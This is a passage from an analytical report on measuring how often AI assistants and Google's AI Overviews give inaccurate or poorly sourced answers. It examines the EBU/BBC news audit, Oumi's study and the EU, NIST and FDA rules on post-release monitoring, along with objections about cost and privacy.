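The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran an unusually large audit of this kind. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity in 14 languages. They used a common set of 30 questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They collected answers from the free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and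 271 journalists graded the answers without being told which assistant wrote each one.

Of 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. This is not a hallucination rate, because it also counts answers with significant problems in sourcing (31%, the most common type) or too little context (14%). Sourcing problems include giving no source as well as citing one that doesn't support the claim. The closest figure to a rate of false statements is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader. Many of these answers were out of date. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

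Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. The overall figure also gives each assistant equal weight, although people use some more than others.

The questions were more realistic than those in most benchmarks, and the organisers didn't choose them for difficulty. But each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The broadcasters also temporarily lifted technical blocks that normally keep some assistants away from their articles. The 2,709 answers covered only 30 questions, which makes them much less informative than if each had answered a different question.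 For example, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Another choice of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different overall result.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and are asking regulators to act. The journalists used written definitions and examples for each rating, and project teams checked every significant problem they recorded. Still, a public broadcaster may judge missing context more strictly than its audience would.

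### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run an earlier round with answers from December 2024, so its own results can be compared over about six months. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, each round would need about 875 answers to reliably detect a fall of that size.

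Two changes to the test could also have affected the measured improvement. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which could hide some improvement. But the EBU had to choose its questions further ahead for the second round, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. This could make the improvement look larger.

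Assistants also declined to answer less often. Across all the broadcasters, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. On SimpleQA, by contrast, OpenAI's newer small model declined more often than the older one.

By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called for continuous independent monitoring and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

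A Polish readership research organisation presented a replication in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports results similar to those in other countries. A replication in a new language is useful, but it doesn't show how the original 22 broadcasters' results have changed.

In a smaller audit, described in Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, Montreal journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for Quebec's top five news stories every day for a month. Of the 839 web addresses they gave him, 311 led to an actual article, and in 142 of those cases the chatbot's summary was accurate. That is 46% of the links that led to an article but only 17% of all the addresses, which shows how much an accuracy rate can depend on the denominator. Roy used one prompt and judged the answers himself, so his results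 may not apply to other kinds of news question.

### Google's AI Overviews: more accurate, less well supported

In 2026 the New York Times published a test of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, a company that builds AI models and tools for checking other models' claims. Oumi typed SimpleQA's questions into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest queries, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Each round covered 4,326 searches, and accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald version of the article.

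Oumi's own account gives smaller samples. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the 91% comes from 1,609 overviews. Oumi kept only those whose citations all pointed to specific passages that it could find, and the rest may have been more or less accurate. It could compare only 158 questions across both rounds:

| Same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
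|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported by the cited sources | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The fall in incorrect answers could be due to chance on this sample, but the fall in fully supported answers probably isn't. The Times describes the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Oumi's chart they are shares of all the overviews. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

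The rate of wrong answers fell, while the rate of answers containing claims that their sources didn't support rose. If Google had published a single hallucination rate, it would have risen or fallen depending on how Google defined hallucination. Both kinds of error matter to users, because an unsupported answer is hard to check even when it's true.

The figures for support are less certain than those for correctness. Oumi's grader saw only the cited passages and each page's title and address, but Google's model may have used other text from the same pages. Oumi's staff checked the grader by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives. If each overview counts as one check, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 12%.

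Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. This addresses the first objection well but not the second, since the corrected version uses the same kind of question.

The second objection matters most for the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Markowska cites an expert estimate that Google shows AI answers for about 20% of searches, which would cut the figure to about 10 million. If ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA questions, the figure would be lower still.

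### What the rules require

None of the main European and American initiatives on monitoring requires a developer to measure or publish a hallucination rate.

| | Status in October 2026 | Covers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk systems | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | General-purpose models | Not required |
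| NIST report, March 2026 | Research report, no duties | Deployed AI systems | Not required |
| FDA consultation, 2025 | Closed, no rules proposed | AI-enabled medical devices | Not required |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to measure hallucination after release. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Act also requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. For a tool that writes text, the accuracy figure could be a hallucination rate, but the Act doesn't specify this, and the figure could come from tests before release. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI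 built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

Most uses in which people encounter hallucinations also fall outside the high-risk category. A system that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, but a similar tool for a law firm generally isn't, and neither is a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

The EU's code of practice asks its signatories to monitor their most powerful models for systemic risks after release. They must always assess four of these risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could follow the code fully without counting wrong answers in ordinary conversations.

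American regulators are at an earlier stage. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued on 30 September according to the law firm Covington (2025), asked companies and clinicians how they measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including which metrics and data sources they use, what triggers a closer look, and how they combine human and automated review. The FDA acknowledged that many devices have undergone mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no duties.

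NIST's report lists hallucination among the problems that have appeared after release, but it mainly describes obstacles to monitoring. Workshop participants complained of a lack of standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. Two companies that monitor hallucination may count different things, whereas doctors in Tayside could order a standard blood test for potassium. Participants also asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

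### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Small organisations can reasonably object to the cost of monitoring. Rao and colleagues list a lack of money, computing power and qualified staff among the barriers. If a person needs ten minutes to check an answer, checking the 4,600 answers in the hospital example would take about 770 hours. An automated grader would reduce that time, but someone would still have to check the grader. The objection is weak for a large developer, because the sample size needed depends on the error rates and hardly at all on the number of users. Measuring a fall from 2% to 1% takes about as many answers for a product with 500 million users as for one with 50,000. A rule could therefore require monitoring only for products above a certain number of users.

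Privacy is a good reason not to share conversations with outside auditors, but a weaker reason not to publish a hallucination rate. A developer can grade conversations from users who have consented and publish a single percentage that identifies nobody. It would also need to state which users and products the percentage leaves out.

Companies may also regard the results as commercially sensitive. Rao and colleagues describe competitive pressure and the low priority organisations give transparency as barriers to monitoring. An overall error rate reveals little about how a model works, and OpenAI has already published field rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A breakdown by task is more sensitive because it shows what customers use the product for, but buyers need it to estimate their own error rate. The developer could publish the error rate for each task without disclosing how much each task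 is used, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could check the full data.

The lack of a common method is a greater commercial problem. A company that uses a strict grader and reports 5% will look worse than a rival that uses a lenient one and reports 1%, so a duty to publish could reward poor measurement. The EBU wants AI companies to publish their results regularly, by language and market. To make those results comparable, a regulator would have to specify how companies sample conversations, what counts as an error, whether the rate is per claim or per answer, and how closely the grader must agree with people. It would also have to require separate figures for false statements and unsupported ones, since the two moved in opposite directions in Oumi's test.
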